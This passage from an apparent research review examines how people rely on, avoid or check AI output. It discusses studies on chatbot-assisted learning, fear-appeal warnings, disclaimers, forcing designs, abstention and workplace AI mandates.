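| 3: reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The large difference in experiment 1 is misleading. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but participants with the chatbot could pass that test by copying its answers. The analysis therefore left out 25 percent of the group without AI but only 3 percent of the group with it, so more people who were bad at fractions remained in the AI group.

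Experiment 2 fixed this by testing everyone before the AI was available. The difference in problems solved shrank from 16 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In experiment 3, both differences were significant.

In experiment 2, the 61 percent of AI users who said they mainly asked for answers did worst afterwards, solving 65 percent of the problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people who worked without AI. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the people who asked for answers may have been less motivated from the start.

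Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get answers in seconds may come to feel that ordinary effort takes too long, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. Neither explanation involves fear or failed effort. The chatbot did what participants asked, so they had plenty of control until the researchers took the chatbot away.

People who get help from AI don't always do worse later without it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which undergraduates who could use AI to study a new topic scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on a test, and the advantage remained a week later. They had spent less of their time writing and more looking for information.

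### Losing the skill to check

Relying on AI may also make people worse at the judgment that checking requires. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, studied people who used a chatbot to judge whether news items were real. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* reports that the study followed 67 people for four weeks. Participants were 21 percent more accurate with the chatbot's help, but by the fourth week their unaided accuracy on new items was about 15 percentage points lower than before the study.

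The researchers classed a fifth of the participants as "Dependency Developers", who gradually went from judging for themselves to accepting the chatbot's answers. One participant said the chatbots had emphasized checking several sources but had taught little about how to examine the images.

MIT News mentions no comparison group that judged news without AI for the same four weeks, so some of the decline could have come from boredom or from later items being harder. The researchers had only about 50 news items to draw on, which makes such a difference in difficulty more likely.

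Fear doesn't seem to have played a part. About a quarter of the participants thought they were getting better at spotting false news, which is the opposite of helplessness. Still, if the decline is real, it could lead to something like helplessness. A person who has lost the skill to spot errors will find that her checks achieve little, and if she stops checking for that reason, she will be right about how little they achieve. She would need to practise before checking was worth her time.

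### Resignation about privacy

In 2019, Nora Draper and Joseph Turow, who study media and communication, described "digital resignation", in which people want to control what companies know about them but feel they can't. Such people may dislike an app's data collection and still press "Accept". Draper and Turow argue that companies encourage this attitude.

Lack of control is central to digital resignation. Resigned people are often worried too, since people who didn't mind being tracked would have nothing to be resigned about. But people can become resigned without having tried and failed, and their resignation may be realistic, since one person who refuses to use a chatbot hardly changes how much data its maker collects from everyone else. Elsa, the German actor who felt she couldn't stop what AI would do to society, was resigned in much the same way.

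Checking an answer differs from protecting privacy because one person's check can change what she does next. Someone who has given up on protecting her data may still look up the dose before taking a medicine that a chatbot recommended. Researchers would have to ask the same people about both to find out whether resignation about privacy extends to checking answers.

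## Explaining AI's risks without causing avoidance or resignation

A public warning about AI can make people more careful, but it could also frighten them away from a useful tool or convince them that nothing they do will help. Health campaigners have faced the same problem for decades, in warnings about smoking and cancer for example. Their research suggests that frightening messages work better when they also tell people what to do.

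### How people respond to a frightening message

Kim Witte's 1992 extended parallel process model describes the response to a warning in steps. Suppose the office worker reads that AI often invents details in email drafts.

1. **She judges the threat.** She considers how bad a mistake would be and how likely it is to happen to her. If the threat seems trivial, she ignores the message.
2. **She judges what she can do.** If the threat seems real, she becomes afraid and considers whether checking the drafts would work and whether she is able to do it. Together, these two beliefs are her sense of efficacy.
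3. **She deals with the danger or with the fear.** If her sense of efficacy is strong enough, she starts checking. If the threat seems greater than her ability to deal with it, she tries to get rid of the fear instead. She may deny the danger, stop thinking about it or get annoyed with whoever sent the warning.

Witte uses "avoidance" to mean avoiding thoughts of the danger, not avoiding AI. A worker who keeps sending AI drafts unread and tries not to think about the risk is avoiding in this sense. A worker who stops using AI may be protecting herself quite effectively, because it can no longer put mistakes in her email. If a warning offers no other protection, giving up AI may be the most obvious option.

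The older protection motivation theory also includes how much trouble it is to protect oneself. *Examining University Students' Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content (AIGC) Verification Intention* (2026) applies it to checking AI output. In its model, students weigh how serious and how likely errors are, whether checking works, whether they can do it, how much effort it takes and what they gain by skipping it. The earlier calculation of when a check is worth the time uses nearly the same quantities. The model predicts whether students intend to check, which may differ from whether they do.

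### What the research on fear appeals found

*A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) combined about 100 studies, mostly on health. Stronger fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour more than weaker ones did, but the correlations were small (0.11 to 0.15). Messages that combined strong fear with high efficacy changed behaviour most, while strong fear with low efficacy produced the most defensive responses, as the model predicts. But threat and efficacy mostly had separate effects that added up, whereas the model says threat should do little good without efficacy.

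*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 people. Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received a frightening message scored higher than 61 percent of the comparison group. The effect was 0.43 when the message also told people that they could take the recommended action or that it would work, and 0.21 when it didn't.

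The model can be read as predicting either that frightening messages work less well when they don't assure people they can act effectively against the threat, or that such messages backfire and leave people worse protected than no message would. The figures support the first prediction, but Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired on average.

A smaller analysis is more favourable to Witte's model. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening Communication*, included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured behaviour. Greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (an effect size of 0.31). This is the better test of the model, but only six studies qualified.

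Some people can also respond badly to a message even when its average effect is positive. Participants in an experiment usually have to read the message, but in daily life a frightened person can stop reading. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear appeals worked better for actions people take once, such as getting a vaccination, than for those they have to repeat. People have to check AI answers repeatedly, perhaps many times a day.

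### Messages about AI that change opinions

Some critics argue that warnings of human extinction distract people from the harm AI already does, such as spreading misinformation or reproducing social biases. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about either AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none.

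Headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, their rating was 0.11 points higher than the control group's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

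Participants who read headlines about extinction rated the danger as greater. Under Witte's model, one might expect them to deny it, because such headlines seldom give readers anything they can do about it. Denial could still come later, or people could accept that the danger is real and then avoid thinking about it.

A public talk and discussion at Harvard had a similar effect on opinion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe if AI development continued unimpeded rose from 50 to 70 percent. People who already knew more about the subject changed their estimates less. The survey had no comparison group, and people who choose to attend a talk on AI and extinction are probably less likely than most to avoid the subject.

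Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that talk of extinction doesn't mobilise the public, partly because people defend themselves against reminders of death. Some of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants more public pressure for AI regulation. To find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition, the team showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, four at a time, and repeatedly asked which was the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest.

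This ranking doesn't show whether any of the messages works. Even the lowest-ranked message might persuade more people to sign a petition than no message would, or the highest-ranked might persuade nobody. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a reason for political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs might therefore lead people to take an AI course instead of contacting their representative.

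These studies measured what people thought or preferred. Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether people signed a petition, but their main results cover only ratings of AI's risks and benefits. None of the studies tracked whether people later used AI less or checked its output more.

### Warnings that people see while using AI

Studies that warn people when they use an AI provide better evidence about behaviour. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments with an invented disease. Participants looked at pictures of tissue with dark and light cells and used the more common colour to judge whether each patient was ill. An AI advised them on 60 samples and was wrong on 10, all of the same type. Participants then judged 25 more samples without the AI.

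In the first experiment, some students read that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80 percent were correct, and some read nothing about its accuracy. In the other two experiments, participants read a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The table shows how often participants misjudged the type of sample on which the AI was wrong.

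| Experiment | What people were told | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 20% of its advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of its advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people online) | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people online) | General warning | 32% | 15% |
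| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any stage | 4% | 6% |

In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, people told about the AI's 20 percent of errors did better on average than people told about its accuracy, but the difference was not significant. Only the group told about the errors did significantly better than the group told nothing, and only in the second half of the AI's advice. Vicente and Matute conclude from this experiment that emphasising an AI's errors is better than emphasising its accuracy.

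The general warning clearly helped in the second experiment, but the same wording made almost no difference in the third while the AI was on. Across both experiments, warned participants made errors on about 24 percent of these samples and unwarned participants on about 32 percent, which suggests the warning had a modest benefit.

The warning may do more to keep people from picking up the AI's bias. In the third experiment, after the AI was switched off, unwarned participants still made significantly more errors than people who had never had its advice, while warned participants did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so this evidence is weaker than it may seem.

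Even with a warning, participants who had the AI made far more errors on these samples than those who worked alone. The AI did help with one other type of sample, which people working alone misjudged 13 percent of the time. Over all 60 samples, though, both groups with the AI were wrong about 6 percent of the time, compared with about 3 percent for people without it. A warning can reduce the harm from a poor AI and still leave people worse off than they would be without it.

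### Instructions to be sceptical

In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested a stronger instruction on 131 people. Participants sorted geometric shapes into two types or judged whether images were real or AI-generated, first alone and then, in a later session, with an AI's advice. The advice was right about 90 percent of the time at the beginning and end of that session, but its accuracy fell steadily to 45 percent in the middle.

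The researchers told one group to use the AI's advice, saying that the AI was very good but might still make some errors. They told the other group much the same, but added that human intuition was a useful guide to the AI's errors and that participants should remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

| | Told to be sceptical | Told to use the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 85.1% | 85.9% |
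| Accepted wrong advice | 44.2% | 46.0% |

The paper's abstract states that scepticism worsened performance, but the overall difference was tiny. The researchers scored how well people told the two categories apart, with 0 meaning guessing. Advice raised the average score by 0.85 in the sceptical group and 0.89 in the other. The only fairly clear difference was that sceptical participants benefited slightly less from correct advice, so the instruction may have caused a little under-reliance without clearly reducing over-reliance.

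When the advice got worse, people reported less trust and more distrust. Neither rating recovered when the advice improved, but their performance returned to its earlier level, so lower trust did not stop them from using good advice.

Several differences between the experiments could explain why a warning sometimes helped in Vicente and Matute's but scepticism hardly did in Peters and Scharlau's:

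- **Whether people could see the right answer.** In Vicente and Matute's task, anyone who looked carefully could usually tell which colour was more common. Peters and Scharlau's participants were right only about two thirds of the time on their own, judging by their average score, while the AI was right about 80 percent of the time. Being told to trust their own judgment gave them a worse guide than the AI.
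- **What the comparison group knew.** Vicente and Matute's unwarned participants read nothing about errors. Both of Peters and Scharlau's groups knew that the AI could be wrong, so the experiment tested whether extra scepticism helped.
- **Whether the errors followed a pattern.** One AI was always wrong about the same type of sample, which a watchful person could learn to recognise. The other made its errors at random.

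The first explanation fits the earlier calculation that a check is worth making only if it is likely to catch an error. It also fits Witte's model, since an instruction to be careful does little for someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones. But these explanations are tentative, because the same warning had different effects in two of Vicente and Matute's own experiments, which used almost the same task. Some of the difference may therefore be due to chance. Neither team measured anxiety.

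### Accuracy figures, uncertainty and standing disclaimers

A warning can also include how often a particular AI is right. In an experiment reported in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar et al., 2024), people read transcripts of an old television game show and guessed which of three contestants was telling the truth. They then saw an AI's guess and could switch to it. The AI was right 20, 40 or 60 percent of the time, depending on the group, and only some participants knew its accuracy.

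When people didn't know how inaccurate the worst AI was, following it made them less accurate than they had been alone. Telling them its accuracy prevented this. People relied on the best AI about equally whether or not they knew its accuracy. Unlike a general call for scepticism, an accuracy figure can therefore put people off a bad adviser without putting them off a good one. Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute the result to people's expectations, which the best AI met and the others did not. Someone very afraid of AI might expect much less of it, and the same figure could then make her rely on it more.

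Unlike an overall accuracy figure, a statement of uncertainty can apply to a single answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with help from an AI search engine. When the AI expressed uncertainty in the first person, people agreed with it less and gave more correct answers, because they accepted fewer of its wrong ones. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Such statements are useful only if the AI expresses more uncertainty when it is more likely to be wrong. If every answer includes one, they become a general disclaimer that doesn't help people identify the wrong answers.

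Tests of standing disclaimers have had mixed results. Peters and Scharlau describe one by Metzger and colleagues, in which a disclaimer shown before a conversation did not change people's attitudes to what a chatbot told them. In another, by Bo and colleagues, a disclaimer that stayed on the screen reduced over-reliance. Peters and Scharlau suggest that constant display may work better. But the first study measured attitudes and the second measured reliance, so constant display may not explain the different results.

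In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) varied the position of disclaimers on short passages of advice and asked 52 people how much the disclaimer had influenced them. Bold disclaimers at the end scored highest, at 3.40 out of 5, but the differences between positions were not statistically significant. Passages with no disclaimer still scored 3.12, so people reported a moderate influence from a warning that wasn't there. This suggests they can't reliably say how a disclaimer affects them.

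Some of Todkar's participants took disclaimers as a sign of honesty. One said the warning made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence in it. Disclaimers could therefore reassure people, but comments from a few participants don't show how often this happens.

Warnings may also help when the danger is persuasion. In experiments reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants saw a general warning before talking to a chatbot that tried to change their views, and others saw none. In one experiment, a third group saw the warning and also learned the chatbot's motives in that conversation. According to the paper, the intervention helped protect people against persuasion. The experiments measured what people believed afterwards, so they don't show whether a warning leads anyone to check a claim.

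Studies of warnings about AI often don't measure whether people look anything up after seeing one. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes three tests that included general warnings or disclaimers. One of them gave medical students the standard message that ChatGPT can make mistakes. All three measured what people accepted, believed or intended to share instead.

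### Rewriting "AI can make mistakes"

In a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults, 70 percent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*). People who were very concerned about AI had 4.55 times the odds of saying its mistakes were frequent, compared with people who had no concern, after adjusting for use, familiarity and other attitudes. Anxious people therefore learn little from a general warning that AI makes mistakes.

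The survey also asked people to highlight words they liked or disliked in sample notices. About four people liked "Verify the results" for each one who disliked it, compared with about 1.5 for "AI can make mistakes". When asked what else they wanted to know, many people asked how to check the results, and some asked how often AI is wrong or which subjects it handles best. One wrote that having to check "seems to defeat the purpose of AI" and asked for quick and easy ways to check.

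For the office worker's email program, a more useful notice might be:

> This draft may contain a wrong date, price or name. Before you send it, compare those details with the email you are answering. This takes about 20 seconds.

The evidence for each part differs.

| Part of the notice | Evidence for it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The likely error | Kelley and colleagues' respondents wanted to know where AI is less reliable | A test of whether naming an error helps people catch it |
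| The check | People preferred advice to verify, and health warnings had larger effects when they included efficacy | A test of whether this wording makes people check AI more |
| The cost | Some people said they skip checks to save time | A test of whether stating a short time changes this |

The details in the notice are invented. A real company would have to learn from its own records which errors are common and time how long the check takes. It could also say how often drafts contain such errors, an addition with somewhat better support from Bhattacharya and colleagues' experiment.

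Suppose someone uses AI to draft emails, and one draft in 20 contains a wrong detail. A check catches 80 percent of these errors, and each error that gets through takes her 100 minutes to fix. Checking a draft would then take 20 seconds and save her four minutes on average. She can't work this out if she sees only the warning "AI can make mistakes". If she thinks checking means redoing the whole email, she may reasonably decide not to check.

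The specific notice has a risk too, because listing dates, prices and names may lead her to overlook a promise that her company can't keep. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning office workers to the specific notice, the general one or none, and planting errors in the drafts, some of the listed types and some of other types. They would record whether people opened the original email, which errors they caught and whether they stopped using the program. They should run the test for several weeks, because people may stop noticing even a good notice after seeing it a hundred times.

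### Could calmer messages hide real danger?

Companies that sell AI benefit when users are calm, and Google employs several of the researchers who ran the survey with the Ad Council Research Institute. These researchers recommend telling people that the models are improving, partly because respondents liked such phrases. But knowing that AI is "constantly improving" doesn't help anyone find an error in today's answer. People may also dislike a warning that reduces errors. Vicente and Matute's general warning did so in one experiment, and it was much like the phrases that Kelley and colleagues advise companies not to repeat.

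A soothing tone can also increase trust without improving the advice. In Su's *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, 227 people saw a chatbot's advice to a fictional woman. Supportive wording increased their emotional trust in the chatbot, but this trust predicted following the advice only when the risk was low. Trust in the chatbot's competence predicted it at both risk levels. This is mildly reassuring about dangerous situations, but people may respond differently when the problem is their own.

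Giving people something to do about a risk is different from telling them not to worry. In research on fear appeals, messages worked best when they described a serious threat together with an effective response. A good notice about AI can be just as frank about the danger as an alarming one. Researchers can test a notice by asking people how often they think the AI is wrong and comparing their answers with its real error rate. A notice that makes people feel better but leads them to underestimate errors has failed, even if they like it.

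The reply has limits, because sometimes no good protection exists. Peters and Scharlau told people that their intuition was a useful guide, but these people were less accurate on their own than the AI was on average. If ordinary users can't detect a dangerous error, such as a miscalculated drug dose, an honest notice should include advice to ask a pharmacist or not to use AI for the task. Some people will then avoid AI for that task, which is the right result.

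Carefully checking an AI's work can't protect a person from risks to society as a whole, such as AI escaping human control. Protecting against these risks takes collective action, such as voting or supporting regulation, and one person's contribution is small. A campaign that promised people they could protect themselves individually would give false reassurance, and they might become more resigned when nothing changed. A campaign can still describe the danger plainly, name a specific decision that a government has yet to make, and explain how public pressure has affected similar decisions before. Researchers have yet to show whether such a message would lead more people to act than a purely alarming one.

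## Deploying AI so that anxious users can check it

Whoever deploys an AI can use a notice to ask people to check its answers, but also decides how long a check takes, how likely it is to find a mistake and whether anyone has time for it. Researchers have tested several ways of changing these conditions. None of their experiments reports separate results for people who are anxious about AI, so any conclusion about anxious users is an inference from general samples.

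### Making checks quick and effective

Checking an AI's answer has to be easier than doing the work again. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking an answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports interviews with 13 junior software developers, who decided whether to use AI mainly based on whether they could check the result. Developers can often check a program by running it. Other workplaces could provide similar tests, such as a tool that calculates a benefit payment without the AI.

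Almost any deployer can easily add links to sources so that users can check an AI's answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 308 US adults each answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI answered some correctly and others incorrectly, with or without an explanation and links to three sources.

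| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(The researchers picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, which is probably why wrong answers were often more convincing than right ones.)

Sources on their own reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. But people opened a source in only about 28 percent of cases, and some said just having links made an answer more credible. A deployer who adds sources should therefore record whether users open them.

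Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They can still improve results on average. The figures in the table imply that if the AI were right nine times out of ten, adding an explanation would raise the share of correct final answers from 63 to 72 percent. But people would catch fewer of the AI's mistakes, which matters more when a mistake could mean a wrong drug dose.

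In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent but did not help them reject wrong advice. *Who Does What?* cites a study in which explanations led people to overestimate how accurate the AI was. People who already doubt their own judgment may find a fluent explanation especially hard to reject.

A second AI tool is a less dependable check because it may make the same mistake. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people were no more accurate on the questions where they most often consulted other AI tools.

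Keeping the evidence on the screen may help anxious users check an AI's answers. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a chatbot or a dashboard of charts for three manufacturing tasks. The chatbot made the work feel easier, but neither tool was consistently more accurate, and people did not prefer the chatbot as the sole basis for later decisions. Figliè and colleagues recommend combining the two tools but did not test the combination.

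Better or quicker checks can also lead an anxious person to start using AI before the checks catch enough errors to protect her. In the model by Huang and colleagues, a worker who gets better at catching errors may switch from doing a task herself to delegating it while she still misses too many, so the quality of her work falls. The simpler calculation of when a check is worth the time gives a similar result. Someone who thinks AI is wrong 20 percent of the time will start using it once checks catch more than half of its errors. If they catch 60 percent, 8 in 100 of her answers will still be wrong, which may be worse than she would do alone.

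### Asking for the user's own answer first

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that interrupt people so that they think before accepting an answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists serve this purpose. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran the best-known test of these designs with AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three times out of four.

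Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. The forcing designs made participants answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion. When the AI suggested removing the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64 percent of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately and 48 percent of the time with forcing. They chose the right ingredient 8 percent of the time without forcing and 27 percent of the time with it. People with no AI got 49 percent right, so forcing undid only part of the harm.

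Forcing did not improve overall accuracy. People chose the right ingredient 57 percent of the time with it and 56 percent without it. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72 to 67 percent when the AI was right. This rough estimate suggests that forcing reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more good advice.

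The three designs did about equally well, so the benefit wasn't specific to asking for an answer first. Forcing worked best for people who enjoy thinking hard, who followed the AI's wrong choice 57 percent of the time instead of 77. The rate for everyone else fell from 50 to 37 percent, but that drop could be due to chance.

Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. The psychologist Giuseppe Riva predicts in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, that consumers will abandon systems that demand effort, though professionals may tolerate them. If he is right, forcing designs could lead people who already find AI unpleasant to avoid it more.

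Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* describes one in which three forcing designs failed to reduce how much AI recommendations biased 373 people's judgments about the risk of violence in psychiatry. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts, some with planted errors. Some participants answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some answered questions about what would happen if a step changed, some answered both kinds, and some answered neither.

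Participants who considered the plan's assumptions accepted flawed work less often than those who considered a changed step. Neither group differed reliably from people who got no questions, and combining the questions did not help. (A second analysis in the paper appears to show that the questions about assumptions made people less accurate than no questions. It probably has right and wrong coded backwards, because it also shows people doing better on the tasks with planted errors, the opposite of the raw results. If so, these questions may work better than the main comparison suggests.)

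The most encouraging recent test is Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec's *Think Before You Accept* (2026), in which 129 students in a university course each wrote a short research proposal and received eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four were sound and four were flawed, including one that cited invented references. All the students had to accept or reject each suggestion, and a randomly chosen half also had to write down why.

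Students who gave reasons accepted 41 percent of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65 percent for the others. They accepted slightly more of the sound ones (86 percent compared with 81), though that difference could be due to chance. Everyone had seen a note that AI content can include mistakes, so the note alone did not stop students from accepting many suggestions unchecked.

The reasons were often shallow, such as "worth adding", so having to write something may have helped mainly by slowing students down. Among students who didn't accept everything, the median time spent on the eight decisions was about five minutes when they had to give reasons and two minutes when they didn't. Some students wrote the same phrase for every flawed suggestion, and an employer who requires reasons without allowing the extra three minutes can expect more repeated answers like these.

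One way to limit the burden is to interrupt people only when they seem too trusting. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), doctors diagnosed invented patients and other people answered science questions, all with advice from a simulated AI. Participants rated their trust in it after every problem. When doctors disagreed with the AI at first, they later accepted 26 percent of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8 percent if it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 percent otherwise.

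In the science task, a ten-second pause at moments of high trust reduced over-reliance. Giving reasons why the AI might be wrong also helped when trust was high, and supporting explanations reduced under-reliance when trust was low. Both kinds of explanation were less useful when people saw them every time. The groups were small, with 20 doctors or 30 other people in each. People also had to keep reporting how much they trusted the system, because the researchers could not reliably infer this from their behaviour.

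### Letting the system decline to answer

An AI can also decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong, which researchers call abstention. This leaves fewer wrong answers for people to accept, but also withholds some right ones. Suppose an AI would get 20 of 100 questions wrong, and it declines to answer 12 of those and 8 that it would have got right. Only 8 of its 80 remaining answers are wrong, so its error rate falls from 20% to 10%, but people have to answer the other 20 questions themselves.

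People may also react when an AI withholds advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. One group got AI advice every time. The other group was told that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and received no advice on two of the decisions. The researchers compared how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when both groups received advice.

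| How people rated their financial expertise | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30 percent | 38.2% switched | 53.3% switched |
| Everyone else | 73.4% switched | 68.1% switched |

Abstention made self-rated experts more willing to take advice. Willingness fell slightly among everyone else, and that fall could easily be due to chance, but the two groups did respond differently. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that confident people tire of reconciling constant advice with their own views.

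Anxious people who doubt themselves are probably more like those who rated their expertise lower. If the fall in that group is real, abstention would make them reject slightly more good advice. It would also leave them without help on the questions that are hardest for the AI, unless the deployer passed those to an experienced colleague.

The experiment tested only how people react when an AI sometimes gives no advice. The AI withheld advice at random, and the advice it gave was always right, so withholding it did not protect anyone from a wrong answer. Switching to the AI's recommendation was not always an improvement, because each decision had two good options and participants had sometimes already chosen one when the AI recommended the other.

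### Showing people whether their checks work

People can be poor judges of how well they check. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports that participants were about 80 percent confident in their checking of one hard problem but were right only 48 percent of the time. It recommends that employers audit work done with AI to find such gaps. An anxious person could instead underestimate her ability to spot mistakes and skip checks that would work. Accurate feedback could correct both overconfidence and underconfidence.

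Ordinary work gives users little feedback on how well they check. If an AI is wrong 5 percent of the time and a check catches 80 percent of its errors, only one check in 25 will find anything. Users also never hear about the errors they missed. A deployer could provide practice cases with planted errors, then show users both what they caught and what they missed. Showing only the catches would encourage users who think checking is useless, but it would make overconfident users more overconfident.

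No experiment seems to have isolated the effect of this kind of feedback. In the cognitive surrender study, people who got feedback rejected more wrong advice, but they also got a bonus. Srinivasan and Thomason's participants learned the right answer after every problem and still relied on the AI too much when their trust was high and too little when it was low. Telling people whether a check would have caught the error may be more useful than telling them whether the answer was right.

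### Undoing, refusing and opting out

Being able to change an AI's output can reduce avoidance, as it did in the experiments with adjustable forecasts. An undo button also makes mistakes easier to fix, which can lead people to check less. In the earlier calculation, AI is wrong 20 percent of the time and each mistake wastes 100 minutes, so a five-minute check that catches 80 percent of errors saves 16 minutes on average. If undoing a mistake takes only 20 minutes, the check saves about three minutes, which is less time than it takes.

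Skipping the check is fine when the worst result is a badly formatted letter. A benefits clerk who wrongly turns down a claim may be able to reverse the decision in minutes, but by then the claimant may have missed a rent payment. Deployers should consider everyone a mistake could affect, and keep the check wherever someone could be harmed before the mistake is noticed.

A person can also refuse a single piece of advice by not opening it. In one of Buçinca and colleagues' designs, people saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked for it, and this worked about as well as the other forcing designs. A broader right to opt out would let anxious people avoid AI, which is a loss only if they would have done better with it. The right must also be usable in practice, because a worker who may do a task by hand has little choice if they must finish as many cases per day as colleagues with AI.

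None of these experiments compared the work of anxious employees who could opt out of using AI with that of employees who had to use it.

### When employees have to use AI

Employers can reduce avoidance of AI, at least as measured by recorded use, by requiring staff to use it. *When Less Is More* (2026) examines a company that opened an AI assistant to its staff in March 2025. By the end of the month, 14.8 percent of the employees in the study had tried it. The company then required them to submit 200 queries, and by the end of April the share had risen to 46 percent. The study had no comparison group, but such a sudden rise probably resulted from the requirement.

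The study treats these first queries as experimentation and raises the question of whether employees had made the assistant part of their work or only wanted to meet the target. A query count can't distinguish a careful user from someone who pastes in old emails just to reach 200. It also doesn't show whether either of them checks the answers.

Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes a Washington Post article on research co-written by Arvind Karunakaran of Stanford University. The research found that requiring employees to use AI may raise productivity at first, but that they later tend to feel devalued and look for mindless ways to comply. Karunakaran recommends encouraging employees to experiment and share what works. The article also cites a report in which more than half of employees had less say over new technology at work than they wanted.

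Forcing anxious employees to use AI doesn't remove their reasons for avoiding it. If they doubt that checks work, or have no time for them, they can go from avoiding AI to accepting its output unchecked. Three of the 13 developers in *Verification-Conditioned Use* worked to deadlines that already assumed they would use AI. If AI saves 15 minutes on a task and the employer shortens the deadline by 15 minutes, an employee who spends five minutes checking the output loses five minutes of their break. Ibrahim and colleagues add that organisations can encourage over-reliance by treating AI as an authority, since this suggests to staff that they needn't oversee it.

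Training may help, but the evidence is indirect. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people from the US Military Academy with the general public and finds the military group less prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. The paper concludes that training in decision-making and AI can reduce this bias. But the academy selects its students, and they differ from the public in many ways, so training may not be the cause.

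Training could also make people trust AI less. One of the developers, whose company provides structured training, said people lose faith in the tool as they learn more about it. Lower trust is useful if it leads people to check more, but not if it leads them to reject good advice. Eight of the 13 developers were allowed to use AI but had no training in it.

Support from managers is the only one of these measures with evidence on anxiety itself. In *AI is fueling job fears. Strong managers can ease them*, Dunham (2026) reports that frequent AI users worry more about losing their jobs, and that strong support from managers can substantially reduce this worry. Easing this worry is worthwhile in itself, but a calmer employee won't necessarily check AI's output more. Karunakaran's advice concerns whether people use AI, not how carefully they use it.

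### What a benefits office should record

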